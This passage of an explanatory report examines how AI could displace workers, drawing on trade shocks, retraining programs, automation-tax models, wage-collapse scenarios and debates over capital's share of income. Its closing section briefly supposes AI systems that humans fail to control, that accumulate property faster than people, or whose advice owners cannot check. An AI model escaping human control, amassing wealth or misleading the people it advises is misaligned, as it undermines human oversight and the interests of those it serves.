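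Chinese imports did less damage in some other countries. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs because they were also selling much more to China, and some Japanese regions gained jobs because their factories could buy cheap Chinese parts. The American losses were small compared with what people fear from AI. Even 2.4 million jobs would be less than 2% of all jobs in the country, but the places that lost them had not fully recovered two decades later.

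### Trade Adjustment Assistance and retraining

In 1962, about forty years before Chinese imports surged, Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered income support and free training to people who lost their jobs because of imports. But officials rejected all 26 applications they received in the first six years (Leibenluft, 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). Later, the approval rate depended heavily on who was president, and it fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981. From 2004 to 2006, during the surge in Chinese imports, TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

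The official evaluation suggested that TAA did little even for the workers it reached. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, compared participants with similar unemployed people who were not eligible. Participants earned less at first because many were in class instead of at work. By the fourth year, they earned either $3,300 less than the others or about the same, depending on the comparison group. The evaluators estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant, not counting any value TAA had in building support for free trade. However, many participants finished training during the Great Recession, and four years may be too short for the benefits to appear.

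Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found a more convincing comparison. The Department of Labor assigned each application to an investigator, and some investigators were much more lenient than others, so whether a group of workers got help was partly luck. In Hyman's data on about 300,000 workers, those who got help gave up about $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who got no help.

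Two-thirds of that gain came from working more, and a third from higher wages. The yearly advantage had disappeared by the tenth year, which Hyman attributes to skills going out of date. The advantage faded only in states where training was short. Hyman estimates that the program earned a return of between 0% and 9% a year, and treats this range as a lower bound, partly because some workers in the approved groups never used the help. Hyman also cites a review of 97 evaluations of other training programs, which found that training often has little effect at first but tends to help after a few years.

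TAA probably failed mainly because it helped too few people too late. Workers first had to prove that they had lost their jobs because of imports, and only about half of those who qualified used any significant part of the program. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that job losses caused by foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote in the 2004 election, and that the effect was larger where officials had turned down more TAA applicants.

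There is already some evidence on retraining people whose jobs are exposed to AI. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, examines 1.9 million cases of government-funded training between 2012 and 2024 and compares trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from people moving into occupations less exposed to AI.

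### The New Deal and the postwar welfare states

Programs that help people who lose their income for any reason have mostly lasted longer than TAA. The United States introduced its most important ones during the Great Depression. By 1933, less than four years after the stock market crash, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Most relied on relatives, charities and local governments, which were running out of money.

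President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal put millions of people to work on public projects, some of them within months. The Social Security Act of 1935 then created old-age pensions and a national system of unemployment insurance. This was fast for such a large reform, but the act left out farm and domestic workers, who included a large share of Black workers. Regular monthly pensions started only in 1940. Unemployment did not return to its 1929 level until the Second World War.

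The war brought further reforms. In 1942 Britain published the Beveridge Report, a plan to insure everybody against poverty, and by 1948 it had put most of the plan into practice and set up a free national health service. In the United States, the GI Bill of 1944 paid for the education or training of nearly eight million veterans, far more people than TAA ever retrained. Wages then grew quickly in most rich countries for about 25 years. Most people waited between ten and twenty years after the crash for a clear improvement.

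This record shows that governments can act quickly once a disaster affects enough voters, though historians still debate how much they acted out of fear of unrest. But disasters don't reliably produce good policy. The same depression that led to Social Security in the United States helped bring Hitler to power in Germany. The better reforms also drew heavily on earlier work. Wisconsin had passed an unemployment insurance law in 1932, and Britain had had a limited scheme since 1911.

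### What if labor is no longer needed?

Employers still needed human labor after each of these upheavals. Crafts describes a theory by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo of why this usually happens. A new technology first displaces workers, but over time it makes the economy richer and creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Railways needed drivers and signalmen, for example, and employers in American towns that lost their factories later hired nurses and cooks. The Depression was different because employers had cut jobs for lack of customers, and most could hire again once spending recovered.

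AGI that could also do physical work might take over the new tasks as well. In that case, the industrial revolution's lesson that wages eventually catch up would no longer hold, whoever is right about Engels' pause. In Allen's account, investment raised wages because the new factories needed workers. If machines could build and run other machines, owners could keep investing without hiring. Retraining would also fail, because the gains that Hyman and colleagues found came mainly from moving to less exposed occupations, and those would be disappearing.

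The comparison could also fail only in part. AI might take over most office work while people continue to build houses and care for the sick. History would then still be a fairly good guide, and judging by the China shock, many office workers would end up in worse-paid jobs or stop working. That might be harder to fix than the loss of factory jobs, because far more people would be looking for new work at the same time.

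Some lessons apply whether or not people can find new jobs. One is that help has to reach people quickly, without requiring them to prove why they lost their jobs. Proof would be even harder to provide for AI than for imports, because the clearest sign of AI's effect on jobs so far is that companies are hiring fewer young people, and a graduate who never got a job has no layoff to point to. Leibenluft suggests helping all displaced workers, with only limited extra support specifically for those affected by AI. Another lesson is that governments should track individuals as well as places, because a region can recover while the people who lost their jobs do not.

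The New Deal's programs would be only partly useful. The government could still use Social Security's records and payment systems to send people money, but it funds the program's pensions mainly with a tax on wages. If wages shrank, the tax would bring in less just as more people needed help.

Even the lessons that seem reliable are based on very few cases. Schneider and Vipond argue in a 2023 paper that the first industrial revolution may be the only precedent for change on the scale AI could bring, and historians still disagree about whether its workers got a fair share of the gains.

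## Why does the speed of change matter?

The same loss of jobs does more harm when it happens quickly. If an occupation shrinks over a generation, most workers can stay until they retire, and young people choose other work. If it shrinks within a few years, employers have to lay people off, and they all look for new jobs at once. Several economists have tried to calculate how fast automation should go. In most of their models, it is better to slow or redirect automation when governments cannot adequately compensate the people who lose from it, but delay also has drawbacks, some of them large.

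### Retirement and layoffs

Suppose one million people work in an occupation, 3% of them retire or leave for other reasons each year, and AI cuts the demand for their work in half. If employers stop hiring, 1,000,000 × 0.97ⁿ workers are left after *n* years. If demand takes 20 years to fall, about 544,000 workers are left, and employers have to lay off about 44,000 to reach the 500,000 they need. If it takes three years, about 913,000 are left, and employers have to lay off about 413,000. If it takes 23 years, they have to lay off almost nobody.

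That averages about 2,200 layoffs a year in the slow case and 138,000 in the fast one, and other employers would have to hire everyone laid off.

This calculation counts only the workers left over at the end. If demand fell by the same percentage every year and employers cut jobs as it fell, they would lay off more people, about 60,000 over 20 years or 427,000 over three, because some of those laid off early would have left later anyway. The 3% departure rate would also change in practice, because people leave a declining occupation sooner if there are good jobs elsewhere and stay longer if there are none.

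A slow decline still hurts some people. In the example, the occupation would have to hire 30,000 beginners a year to stay the same size, but it hires none for 20 years. Young people can usually adjust more easily than a 50-year-old because they have not spent decades learning the trade, but they need to know about the decline before they train for the job. A student who graduates in the year hiring stops has already paid for the degree. The weak hiring of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI looks like the beginning of this slower kind of decline.

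Some companies have moved much faster. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey announced that the payments company Block would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools let it manage with fewer people, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026).

### The queue for retraining

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares a slow and a fast transition that both end with machines doing 35% of all work. The slow one takes 14.6 years to get from 10% to 90% of that level, and the fast one takes 4.4 years. Displaced workers retrain for other jobs, which takes about ten months on average when there is no queue. But retraining can move only 2.6% of the workforce into new jobs each year. That would be just enough to keep up with job losses in the worst year of the slow transition. In the worst year of the fast one, job losses are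 more than three times as high.

The queue then grows, and some people stop waiting and retire early or claim disability benefits. The share of displaced workers who leave the labor force permanently rises from 8% in the slow transition to 26% in the fast one. In a country with 100 million workers, that would be about 2.5 million people in the slow case and 8.2 million in the fast one, even though machines take over the same amount of work in both.

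The fast transition also brings the gains sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that it is worth the extra losses only if the rest of the transition raises productivity by at least 12%. This threshold falls to 7.2% if the free time of people who stop working is valued at 58% of what they would have earned. Forecasts by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, imply gains of between 4.1% and 9.4%, so whether the fast transition is worth it depends on which forecast is right and how much free time is worth.

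The result depends even more on retraining capacity. If the system could retrain twice as many people, the 7.2% threshold would fall to 3.4%, and the faster transition would be justified even under the lower OECD forecast. But nobody has measured how many people a country can move into new jobs each year, and Levy Yeyati's figure is an assumption. For comparison, the main federal training program in the United States trained only about 37,000 displaced workers in its 2024 program year, though many people find new work without it. The threshold also rises with the amount of automation, from 3.8% if machines eventually do 25% of all work to 9.9% if they do 45%.

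### Why companies may automate too fast

A company that replaces its staff lengthens the queue of displaced workers but does not pay for the harm to the others in it. At the worst moment of the slow transition, each additional displaced worker costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, slightly more than the 1.22 years lost through that worker's own transition. For a worker displaced five years later, the cost to the others is only 0.46 years. Some companies would therefore profit from automating at the worst moment even though society would be better off if they waited.

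Beraja and Zorzi (2022) give another reason in *Inefficient Automation*. A clerk who loses a job at 40 may earn a decent wage again at 45, but banks rarely lend against uncertain future wages. The clerk probably has little saved, too. The median American household had only $1,714 in readily available savings in 2010, according to a figure quoted in *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024). A dollar is therefore worth far more to the clerk in the first years after the layoff than later.

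The company compares the price of the software with the wages it will save, but does not consider when the clerk needs money most. Slower automation would reduce the clerk's later gains but preserve income in the years when it is hardest to replace. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that slowing automation can be efficient even if the government does not care about inequality. Under the best policy in the 2022 version of their paper, automation takes 47 years instead of 20 to get halfway to its final level, and welfare rises by about 4%.

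That result depends on the assumption that the government can tax automation but cannot give displaced workers enough money to get through the transition. If it could do both, most of this reason for slowing automation would disappear. Generous unemployment benefits, or loans that people repay from later wages, would help the clerk without keeping useful software out of the office.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that workers are also customers. Suppose ten companies sell to the same public, and one of them automates some jobs. If the laid-off workers' lost wages reduce total sales by $100, that company loses $10 and its nine rivals lose the other $90. The paper proposes a tax on automation equal to the harm to the rivals. The revenue would fund both payments and retraining for displaced workers, because payments alone might give them less reason to retrain. The lost sales matter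 less if displaced workers soon find new jobs, or if company owners spend their extra profits.

### Taxing automation or slowing the technology

Lehr and Restrepo study a technology that eventually makes everyone better off but hurts some workers for years. In their model, machines can take over certain jobs and become cheaper over time. Wages in those jobs fall with the price of the machines, because employers would otherwise buy them. Workers stay in the job at lower pay until they manage to move to other work.

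Few workers in affected jobs move to better ones quickly. Lehr and Restrepo estimate from American data that only 2.7% of affected workers in routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, move to a better job each year. The figure is 1.8% for workers who compete with Chinese imports. At 2.7% a year, about three-quarters would still be in their old job after ten years if nobody retired.

By their estimate, the automation of routine work after 1985 left the affected workers 1–3% worse off over the whole transition and other workers 8% better off. The best response would have been a tax of about 7.5–10% on automation technology for the first ten years, then phased out gradually. Affected workers would have gained 2–4 percentage points, turning their loss into a gain, and everyone else would have lost 1–2 points. If workers can save, the best policy is to block the technology entirely for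 the first four or five years. Like advance notice, this gives people time to put money aside and start looking for other jobs.

This does not mean that the technology itself should improve more slowly. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that halving the speed of progress would have reduced welfare by 0.42%, even if the government had done nothing else. A small tax mainly discourages companies from buying machines that would barely have paid for themselves, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower progress makes every machine more expensive, including the most useful ones, and raises no revenue. On this reasoning, a modest tax on AI that replaces call-center staff is easier to defend than a pause in AI research. However, people also propose pauses for safety reasons, which the model leaves out.

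The best tax on automation would be zero if governments could pay exactly the people who lost out, but they usually can't identify those people. Trade Adjustment Assistance was meant to reach them, but Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of wages lost to imports. Broader programs reach the people who lost out but also many who lost nothing, so they are an expensive way to help a small group. That objection would be weaker if AI disrupted most jobs, because most of the money would then go to people who needed it.

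A gradual policy also has to last. Colombia cut its tariffs by an average of 45 percentage points between 1990 and 1992. Lehr and Restrepo find that a much slower reform would have been better, with tariffs still at a quarter of their original level in 2000. The government had planned to go slowly, but feared that companies would not believe in a gradual reform and that opponents might stop it halfway. A temporary tax on automation could instead last too long, because the workers and companies it protected would have a reason to lobby to keep it.

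### Steering

Governments could also try to influence what kind of AI companies build. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, argue that an innovation is better for workers if it complements their work, if the goods it affects take a lot of labor to produce, and if the workers who benefit are relatively poor. In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs and offer the drivers little in return, with a headset that could make less skilled workers more productive by guiding them through complicated tasks step by step. Governments could encourage technology like the headset by taxing labor less, considering jobs when they fund research, and giving workers a say in which technology their employers adopt.

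Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology is most useful where the safety net works badly. As technology reduces the value of labor, steering becomes more useful up to a point. Beyond that, it becomes less useful and redistribution becomes the better policy, because protecting work that hardly earns anything achieves little. Korinek therefore recommends steering mainly to allow time to build other sources of income.

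It is hard to predict which technology will help. The headset helps the beginner, but it may lower the pay of an experienced mechanic whose knowledge is no longer rare. Recordings of the work could later train a robot that replaces them both, as the power loom replaced Britain's hand-loom weavers.

Anthropic cites this research in support of managing the pace of displacement if disruption reaches the level it associates with roughly 10% unemployment. It would then support government rules and incentives, provided they applied to all firms. Lehr and Restrepo's results suggest that waiting until then would be late, because in their model the tax helps most near the beginning, when most affected workers are still in their old jobs and have time to save.

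### Wages that rise before they collapse

In these models, displaced workers can move to other work, but AGI that can also do physical work might leave them none. Korinek argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages rose so much after the industrial revolution because people could build more machines but could not quickly produce more workers, which kept labor scarce. Machines that can do everything a worker does would end that scarcity.

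In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model all work as very small tasks, ranked by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do harder tasks over time. The economy needs all the tasks, so the work left to people becomes more valuable at first.

House building gives an idea of why. If machines could do everything except the wiring, the number of new houses would depend on the number of electricians. Other builders would learn wiring, and they would earn good money, because the rest of the house would be cheap and construction would have to wait for the wiring. If machines then learned to do most of the wiring too, there would no longer be enough work that only humans could do. Some people would have to compete with machines, and no employer would pay them more than a machine costs. Because any electrician could replace any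 other, all electricians' pay would fall to that level.

In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, machines are plentiful and the tasks depend strongly on one another. Their formula gives the following results, with output and wages both starting at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
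| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

For most of the transition, workers do extremely well. Then wages fall by 85% while machines take over only another 8% of tasks. A government that watched only wages would see nothing wrong until wages were about to collapse. Labor's share of income starts to fall a little earlier, so it might give some warning.

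This example holds the number of machines constant. In reality, companies would build more of them, which raises wages by making the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and investment. If automation is slow enough and some tasks always remain for people, Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever. They simulate four cases:

- **Business as usual.** Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages keep rising.
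- **AGI in 20 years.** Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- **AGI in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation.** Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some stay out of reach. Wages collapse, then start to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

The exact dates mean little, since they depend on parameters chosen for illustration, and no large economy has ever grown by 18% a year for long. The shape of the wage curve matters more. Steady wages and low unemployment in the first years of AI are compatible with all four cases, so they are little evidence of which one will happen.

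Full automation might not ruin wages. In an extension of the model, AI also speeds up research, which makes everything more productive and can start wages growing again after a collapse. Scarce land or minerals could make the collapse worse, but people might insist on human judges and priests, and enough such jobs could keep labor scarce. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) concludes that income from work collapses only if the tasks that need people disappear faster than technology and the surrounding economy raise the value of those that remain.

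If wages were heading for a collapse, slowing automation could prevent it. In the 20-year case, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would leave automation alone until year 14 and hold it back from then on. This is nearly the reverse of Lehr and Restrepo's advice to tax automation early and then stop. Their advice is for workers who need time to move to other jobs. With AGI there would be no other jobs to move to, so the limits would have to be permanent. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost 100% of what it could have produced. Compensating workers would then cost far less than delaying automation, since a small part of the extra output could replace all the lost wages, provided that people without work could still secure a share of it.

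### The cost of delay

Delay does the most harm when it affects medicine, because a government can compensate laid-off workers afterward but can't help patients who have died. Suppose AI helps develop a drug that would prevent 20,000 deaths a year. If the drug arrives three years late, about 60,000 people it could have saved will die.

Delay also keeps prices higher for longer. If AI cut the price of basic legal advice from $2,000 to $200, many people who now go without it could afford it, and each year of delay would make them wait another year. Such losses are easier to overlook than an office closure, which makes the local news, because they are spread over millions of people.

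The economic cost of delaying AI depends on whether AI raises income once or raises the growth rate. If AI makes the economy 7% richer once and for all, a five-year delay costs five years of that gain. If AI instead raises yearly growth from 2% to 4%, a five-year delay leaves incomes about 9% lower in every later year than they would have been without it. The estimates by Levy Yeyati and by Lehr and Restrepo concern one-time gains, so they may understate the cost of slowing a technology that raises the growth rate.

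The effects of slowing AI therefore depend heavily on how a government does it. A tax on chatbots that replace call-center staff would not delay a new drug, but a halt to the development of more capable general models might, because the same model can answer customers and help chemists. Delay helps workers only if they use the time to prepare. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the four or five years without machines are valuable because workers know what is coming and save for it. If people did not know which jobs were at risk, or could not find a training place, the same delay would postpone the gains from AI and leave most workers no better prepared.

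## Who would gain and who would lose without new policies?

If AGI arrived and governments changed nothing, the owners of companies and computing equipment would gain the most. People who live on wages would get a much smaller share of national income, though many might still be able to buy more than they can today. People who own nothing and countries that depend on selling cheap labor are the most likely to end up poorer. Economists disagree about how far workers' share of income would fall, partly because nobody knows what people will want to buy once machines can make almost everything.

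### Machines that need workers and machines that don't

Workers have received roughly 60% of all income for a very long time, despite two centuries of automation. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, called this "incredibly surprising" in a June 2026 debate with Philip Trammell, which Patel hosted. This steady share is less surprising if machines and workers are complements, because a company then needs to pay for both.

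Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make with what it has. A common one is

Y = (0.6 × L^r + 0.4 × K^r)^(1/r)

where Y is output, L is labor and K is capital, or machines for short. The number r measures how easily machines can replace people. They are complements if r is below 0 and substitutes if it is above 0, and at r = 1 a machine can do anything a worker can. If competition pays workers and machines what they add to output, the formula for the labor share is

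labor share = 1 / (1 + ⅔ × (K/L)^r)

The table starts with one machine per worker and a wage of 1, and then adds machines.

| Machines per worker | Complements (r = −1) | Substitutes (r = 0.5) | Perfect substitutes (r = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | share 60%, wage 1 | share 60%, wage 1 | share 60%, wage 1 |
| 10 | share 94%, wage 2.4 | share 32%, wage 1.9 | share 13%, wage 1 |
| 100 | share 99%, wage 2.7 | share 13%, wage 4.6 | share 1.5%, wage 1 |
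| 1,000 | share 99.9%, wage 2.8 | share 4.5%, wage 13.2 | share 0.15%, wage 1 |

A delivery firm with ten drivers gets little from an eleventh van. If every firm buys extra vans, each van brings in less money and drivers can ask for higher pay, so the drivers' share of income rises. Labor's share across the economy has stayed near 60% instead of climbing toward 100% because inventions have also made each worker more productive, which has the same effect in the formula as adding workers. Self-driving vans need no drivers, so they stay useful however many there are, and their owners collect a growing share of the income.

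Wages can rise even as the labor share falls. In the middle column, wages rise thirteenfold while the labor share drops below 5%. But each column holds r fixed, and AI could raise r. If an economy with ten machines per worker moved from the first column to the last, wages would fall from 2.4 to 1. Wages collapse in a similar way in Korinek and Suh's model.

### When machines can do every essential task

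A single number for the whole economy doesn't show which jobs growth depends on. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay the same size without limiting growth.

Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all work, including physical work through machines they control, and that computing power will keep growing. Companies then automate all the bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, that work would become so expensive that using computers would pay. In a simplified version of the model, output becomes

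Y = A × (Q + c × L)

where Q is the amount of computing power, c is the computing power needed to do one worker's job, and A is what a unit of computing power can produce. People and computers now add to output separately. A worker earns A × c, the value of the computing power saved by employing a person, and this wage does not rise when companies build more data centers. With 100 workers and c = 1, the labor share is 50% if there are 100 units of computing power, 10% if there are 900, and 1% if there are 9,900.

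This endpoint could be some way off. Restrepo gives estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, and *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² in 2025. Matching eight billion brains would take between 800 and 800,000 times as much capacity. If capacity doubled every year, that would take ten to twenty years, and the labor share in this model would still be about half at that point. However, software may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

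Restrepo concludes that wages would be higher on average than before AGI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider this "much less assured". Restrepo's model compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose during the rest of the transition. They also doubt that very rich owners would keep paying workers what their work is worth.

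Workers' share of income would stay well above zero if people still did some essential work. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, walking and handling objects can take far more computing power than mathematics, so people might keep physical jobs for a long time. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), workers' share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60% if new tasks keep pace with automation. Both figures depend on assumptions about new tasks that nobody can observe yet.

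### A smaller share of a larger income

Suppose the poorer half of a country earns 25% of all wages and 2% of all income from capital. Its share of total income is then 0.25 × the labor share + 0.02 × the capital share. The last column of the table sets today's total income at 100 and assumes that output grows tenfold.

| Labor share | Poorer half's share of all income | Its income after tenfold growth |
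| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 15.8% | 158 |
| 20% | 6.6% | 66 |
| 5% | about 3.2% | about 32 |

Today the poorer half has an income of 15.8. If the labor share fell to 5% while output grew tenfold, that income would double to about 32, while the richer half's would rise to more than eleven times its current level. Inequality would be extreme, but the average person in the poorer half would be better off. Whether that is a good outcome depends on whether one cares more about poverty or inequality.

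The doubling depends on growth. With a labor share of 5%, output has to grow fivefold before the poorer half's income returns to its starting level. If output only doubled, the poorer half would lose 60% of its income.

Who gains also depends on who owns capital within the poorer half. In the tenfold case, that half's wages fall from 15 to 12.5, while its capital income rises from 0.8 to 19, so all of its gain comes from its 2% share of capital income. A family with some savings in company shares does very well, but a family with only wages loses a sixth of its income, even though the country is ten times as rich.

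Small gains from automation could do more harm than large ones. Suppose the labor share fell only to 50% but output grew by just 5%. The poorer half would lose about 10% of its income, and there would be little new wealth to compensate it with. In the debate Patel hosted, Trammell called this possible but unlikely, because technology that could replace so many workers would probably also make the economy grow quickly. Imas was more worried about a slow version in which people keep finding work but for less money. This happened to American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, as automatic exchanges gradually replaced them.

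### Capital in the 22nd century

The illustration keeps the ownership of capital fixed. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that ownership would become more and more concentrated. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Their fortunes therefore grow faster until a war or a wasteful heir reduces them.

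Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. While machines needed workers, building more machines lowered the return on capital and raised wages, so inequality of this kind corrected itself. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. But full automation would remove this correction. They define full automation as a world where capital is abundant and machines can make everything people value, or a close enough alternative. People might still work there, possibly for high wages.

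Income inequality would first rise to the level of wealth inequality. The United States has a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as labor's share of income approached zero. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

But people own different assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and housing makes up about half of what the poorer half own. An ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help produce chips or robots, so Trammell and Patel expect it to gain much less than company shares. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1%. The Gini coefficient for shares is well over 0.9, and Trammell and Patel suggest that the income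 Gini could reach something like 0.95.

Inequality would stay at that level if everybody paid the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. But they expect differences in saving and returns to push it higher. Suppose two families each have $1 million and earn 20% a year on it. One reinvests 90% of its earnings and the other 50%. After 30 years, the first family is about eight times as rich as the second. In the past, a family that had fallen behind could catch up by working, but in a fully automated economy its wages would hardly matter.

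Differences in investment returns could widen the gap further. The fastest-growing companies are often private, and only founders, early employees and large investors can get shares in them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. New founders now regularly overtake people with old fortunes, but this would stop if AI systems started the new companies and people who were already rich owned the AI. Eventually almost everything would belong to the biggest savers among those who were rich when automation was completed and their heirs. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could prevent this.

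A large jump in inequality is a safer prediction than an endless spiral. The jump requires only that capital comes to receive most of the income, that its ownership stays roughly as it is, and that governments redistribute little. The spiral also requires generations of stability, with no confiscation, no ruinous wars and no heirs who waste the money.

### Would people still pay for people?

The best argument that labor's share of income will stay well above zero is that customers sometimes want a person to do the work. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where the human is some of what the customer is buying, including teaching, nursing, therapy, child care, hospitality and art.

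As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on things that machines make cheaply. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today, although people eat more. The money people saved on food went to manufactured goods and then to services. Imas expects AI to shift spending again, toward services provided by people. In one of Imas's experiments, when an art print was the only copy, people bid 44% more for it if it was made by a human, but only 21% more if it was made by AI.

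Trammell took this objection seriously enough to write a long reply, published as Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). It begins with an example in which Imas's side wins. Suppose machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction, human services can give at most 1, and each extra unit of either adds less than the last:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

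Nobody in this example needs human services. But if the supply of those services stays at one unit per person while the supply of machine-made goods rises from one unit to five and then ten, labor's share of income rises from 9% to 52% and then 99%. People with ten units of machine-made goods have almost no use for more, so the price of those goods falls close to zero and nearly all spending goes to workers such as singers and nurses.

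Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall, because the example assumes that nobody invents anything new. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and tents, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and they still spend almost nothing on singers. Similarly, original Coca-Cola had over half of the American soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, mainly because companies invented so many other drinks. AI could speed up the invention of new products.

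Customers also have limited time, and human services usually take up some of it, while machine alternatives keep improving. A passenger who prefers a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even if the ride were free. A concert could similarly lose its audience to better machine-made entertainment, however cheap the tickets were.

Imas replies that craftsmen lost business to factories when most people were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods, and that today's billionaires buy plenty of handmade goods. In a comment on that essay, Trammell answers that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers.

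The two disagree less than this exchange suggests, since Imas accepts that the overall labor share may shrink and claims only that it will remain substantial. Nearly 50 million Americans work in the relational sector as Imas defines it, but many of them have their jobs because no machine can do the work yet. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how many patients would pay more for a human nurse than for an equally good robot. The art experiment doesn't help either, because it measured how much people value owning the only copy. Imas wants researchers to ask customers directly what they would pay to keep a person involved in each kind of service.

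Services provided by people could also keep up labor's share of income without helping most workers. If a few famous performers earned most of the money, everyone else's wages could shrink to almost nothing as a share of income.

### Other limits on capital

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share but doubts that it would reach 100%. For investment to raise it that far, owners would have to keep adding machines forever, and they will add another only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and compensate the investor for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder, because next year's chip makes this year's less valuable. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a $100 machine has to earn $33 a year. Once machines are so plentiful that another would earn less than that, investment only replaces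 old machines, and capital's share might stop at 70% or 80%.

Trammell and Patel expect returns to be very high in a fully automated economy. A robot that could build a copy of itself in a year would earn a return of about 100% a year, well above Albrecht's threshold, as long as land, energy and materials did not run short. Even in Albrecht's intermediate outcome, with capital's share at 70–80%, the poorer half in the earlier illustration would get between 6.6% and 8.9% of all income, roughly half of its present share.

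Thompson and colleagues suggest that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth even after AGI. That would not necessarily help workers, since the money would go to mine owners. A bottleneck protects wages only if people supply whatever is scarce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that people might supply one such scarce service by checking AI's work. A company can run thousands of AI agents at little cost, but it still needs somebody who can tell whether the results are right. This could make experienced engineers and doctors very valuable. It would help beginners less, because they cannot yet judge the work, and human checking would matter less once companies trusted AI to check other AI.

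### Cheaper goods

Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* accepts Trammell and Patel's logic that capital will take most of the income, but doubts that this would be a problem. If machines make food, clothes and medical advice almost free, a small income could buy a comfortable life.

Falling prices could limit what owners earn. In the debate, Patel noted that the number of transistors in the world has grown perhaps a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, because prices dropped faster than quantities rose. If robots followed the same pattern, their owners would not take over the economy. But for AI at least, new uses are keeping up with the supply of computing. Patel also pointed out that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more now than three years ago, even though better chips exist, because improved models have made computing time more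 valuable.

Lower prices also help only people who have something to spend. A family that loses its wages and owns no capital cannot buy food, however low the price. Some things may not get cheaper at all, such as homes near good schools or apartments with a sea view, because their value depends on location and richer neighbors can bid up the price.

### Who would still own the machines?

All of these calculations assume that today's owners and their heirs keep what they own. Over several generations, this depends on a number of other assumptions:

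- People survive the arrival of AI far more capable than they are, and remain in control of it.
- AI systems do not come to own capital themselves.
- Owners can still tell whether their AI advisers are serving them well.
- Courts and governments protect private fortunes of any size.
- Governments able to tax those fortunes choose not to.

The second assumption may be the weakest. If AI systems could own property, their wealth would probably grow faster than anyone else's, because they would have more information about new investments than any person and could spend almost nothing on themselves. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, a reader predicts that the human share of capital would then fall to roughly zero.

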